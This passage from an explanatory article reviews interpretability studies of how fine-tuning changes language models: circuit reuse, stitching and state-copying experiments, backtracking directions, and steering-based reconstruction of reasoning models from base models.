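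In the base model, the researchers found a *circuit*, a set of connected components that performs a task. It had 72 attention heads, which move information between tokens. One group of heads finds the position of the right object, another passes the position on, and a third uses it to fetch the object. When the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the same 72 heads gave 73% accuracy in Goat and 72% in FLoat.

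That is almost nine-tenths of the tuned models' accuracy, which is good evidence that the circuit survived, but only about two-fifths of the improvement over the base model. When Prakash and colleagues searched the two tuned models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included most of the original ones. The additional heads did the same kinds of work.

To find out which step had improved, they ran a tuned model and the base model on the same prompt and copied the outputs of selected heads from the tuned model into the base model. Copying the outputs of the object-fetching heads alone raised the base model to the tuned models' accuracy. But a head's output depends on both what the head does and what it received. In the doubt example, copying the output 6 into B would raise B's output to 6 whether the late layers had a larger multiplier or received a stronger signal.

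Copying only the outputs of the heads that pass on positions also raised accuracy substantially, even though the base model's own heads still fetched the object. At least part of the improvement therefore came from better inputs to the object-fetching heads. Measuring how much those heads themselves improved would also require running their tuned versions on the base model's state.

### A changed answer with its cause in the early layers

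A change in how a model reads out information can occur outside the late layers. *Represented but misread* asked models whether German texts came from a human or an AI. It scored their answers with a sensitivity measure that is zero at chance and negative when a model ranks the texts in the wrong order. On textbook summaries, supervised fine-tuning lowered the score from −0.12 to −0.50 in OLMo 2 and from 0.43 to −0.04 in Apertus, another open model. Simple classifiers could still separate the two kinds of text using the models' activations.

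The study found that the weights responsible were mainly in the early layers, rather than in the last layers, which produce the answer. It tested this by *stitching*, which joins the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another.

The study then copied states between versions at selected tokens. From about the middle of the network onwards, copying the states at the tokens after the text, which contain the question, transferred the change in the answers, but copying the states at the text tokens did not. The late layers were therefore receiving a different state at the question, and by that depth the representation of the text contributed little to the change.

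### Rebuilding a reasoning model from base-model parts

Whole behaviours can also differ after fine-tuning because a component changed or because its trigger did. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied *backtracking*, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. They found a direction in the activations of the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and added it to both that model and a version fine-tuned on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Adding it caused backtracking only in the fine-tuned version. The direction existed before fine-tuning, so the change must include what later layers do with it.

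Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to reconstruct the difference between base models and reasoning models, an approach they call *constructive model diffing*:

1. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result, using a small sparse autoencoder.
2. For each category, they trained a steering vector for the base model. Training made the steered base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's next token where the two models disagreed.
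3. The base model then solved new problems. Whenever the models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations selected a category, and the matching vector steered the base model.

If this hybrid matches the reasoning model, the base model could already carry out the steps, and training mainly taught it when to use them. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics problems for three reasoning models trained from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B.

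| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Steered base model | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Supervised, on another model's reasoning | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| QwQ-32B | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 69.7% | 77.9% | 97.9% | 29% |

Across three benchmarks, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for four models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for supervised training, but this matches their detailed results only if QwQ-32B is included. The average recovery was about 8% for the four models trained only on another model's reasoning.

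They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly changes when a model uses its existing abilities, while supervised training on another model's reasoning changes the abilities themselves. The evidence for the claim about reinforcement learning is fairly strong. Steering affected only about 5% to 12% of tokens, and random vectors made the base model worse. Choosing categories at random reduced recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%.

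But the vectors were trained to reproduce the reasoning model's tokens, so they did not come from the base model alone. The reasoning model also determined when to steer and which vector to use. As in the token-exchange experiments, a few inserted tokens may account for much of the gain. High recovery therefore shows that the base model can continue well after small corrections, but not that training left the components unchanged.

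Low recovery is harder to interpret because it could mean that supervised training created new components, or that one vector per category was too crude to activate existing ones, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge. The backtracking result supports a changed component for one pair of Llama models. The hybrid recovered almost nothing for that pair, and the base model's later layers did not respond to the backtracking direction.

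A study of addition similarly separates what a model writes from how it uses what it reads. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) gave three successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct each other's written reasoning. All three answered more accurately when they read the final version's reasoning, and they did about equally well when they read the same reasoning. The gain in accuracy therefore came mainly from changes in the reasoning the models wrote, rather than in how they used it.

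But the versions processed that text differently. Dalton blocked attention to individual steps in the reasoning and measured how much the later predictions changed. Blocking a step that applied a carried digit had a larger effect after preference optimization and in the final version than after supervised fine-tuning. Classifiers could read the carried digits from the activations about equally well after supervised fine-tuning and in the final version. Altering those activations mostly failed to change the answer, so it remains unclear whether the models use the information the classifiers read.
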